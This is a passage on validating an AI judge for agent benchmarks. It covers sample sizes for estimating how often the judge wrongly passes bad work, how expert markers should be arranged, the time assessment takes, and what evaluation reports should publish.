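The sample needs enough bad work to measure how often the judge wrongly passes it. If experts fail only 25 submissions and the judge passes five of them, the true rate of wrong passes could be about 16 points above or below 20%. With 100 failed submissions, the margin is about eight points. A reasonable minimum is to draw submissions at random from every task type until experts have passed at least 100 and failed at least 100. Each submission should count once, because several rubric items on one page are not independent evidence.

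This is enough to estimate the judge's overall error rates. To support a ranking, evaluators need a sample for each agent, preferably from the same tasks. Even with 100 failed submissions per agent, they could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more in how often the judge wrongly passes them. For a benchmark as small as AgencyBench, it would be simpler to have experts mark all 138 tasks for the two or three agents whose order matters.

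At least two experts should mark the sample, but they need not all mark every case. In *iRULER* (2026), two English tutors marked the same 24 essays and divided another 72 between them. For a sample of 200, two experts could both mark 50 and split the rest, with a third settling disagreements. The experts should not have written the rubric or the judge's instructions, and should not see the judge's marks or the agents' names. They should also use the software themselves, since EvoWeb's engineers agreed with its judge far less often on cases where they had to open the application.

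Experts in *GDPval* spent 109 minutes on average assessing a deliverable, and at that rate the 250 assessments would take about 11 working weeks. A game like Gomoku should be much quicker to assess. A team that has time for only 50 assessments can still detect a very poor judge, but should not use the result as evidence that a small lead is real.

Fiedler's checklist for reports covers error rates, confidence intervals and the design of the human sample. Combined with the details missing from AgencyBench, it suggests publishing the following:

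- how the team chose the submissions, and which agents and task types they came from
- the experts' and the judge's marks for every submission, so that others can calculate any measure
- the type of kappa and its weights, together with the raw agreement
- the agreement between the experts on the work they both marked
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each agent, with confidence intervals
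- whether the benchmark's scores include a correction, and which one
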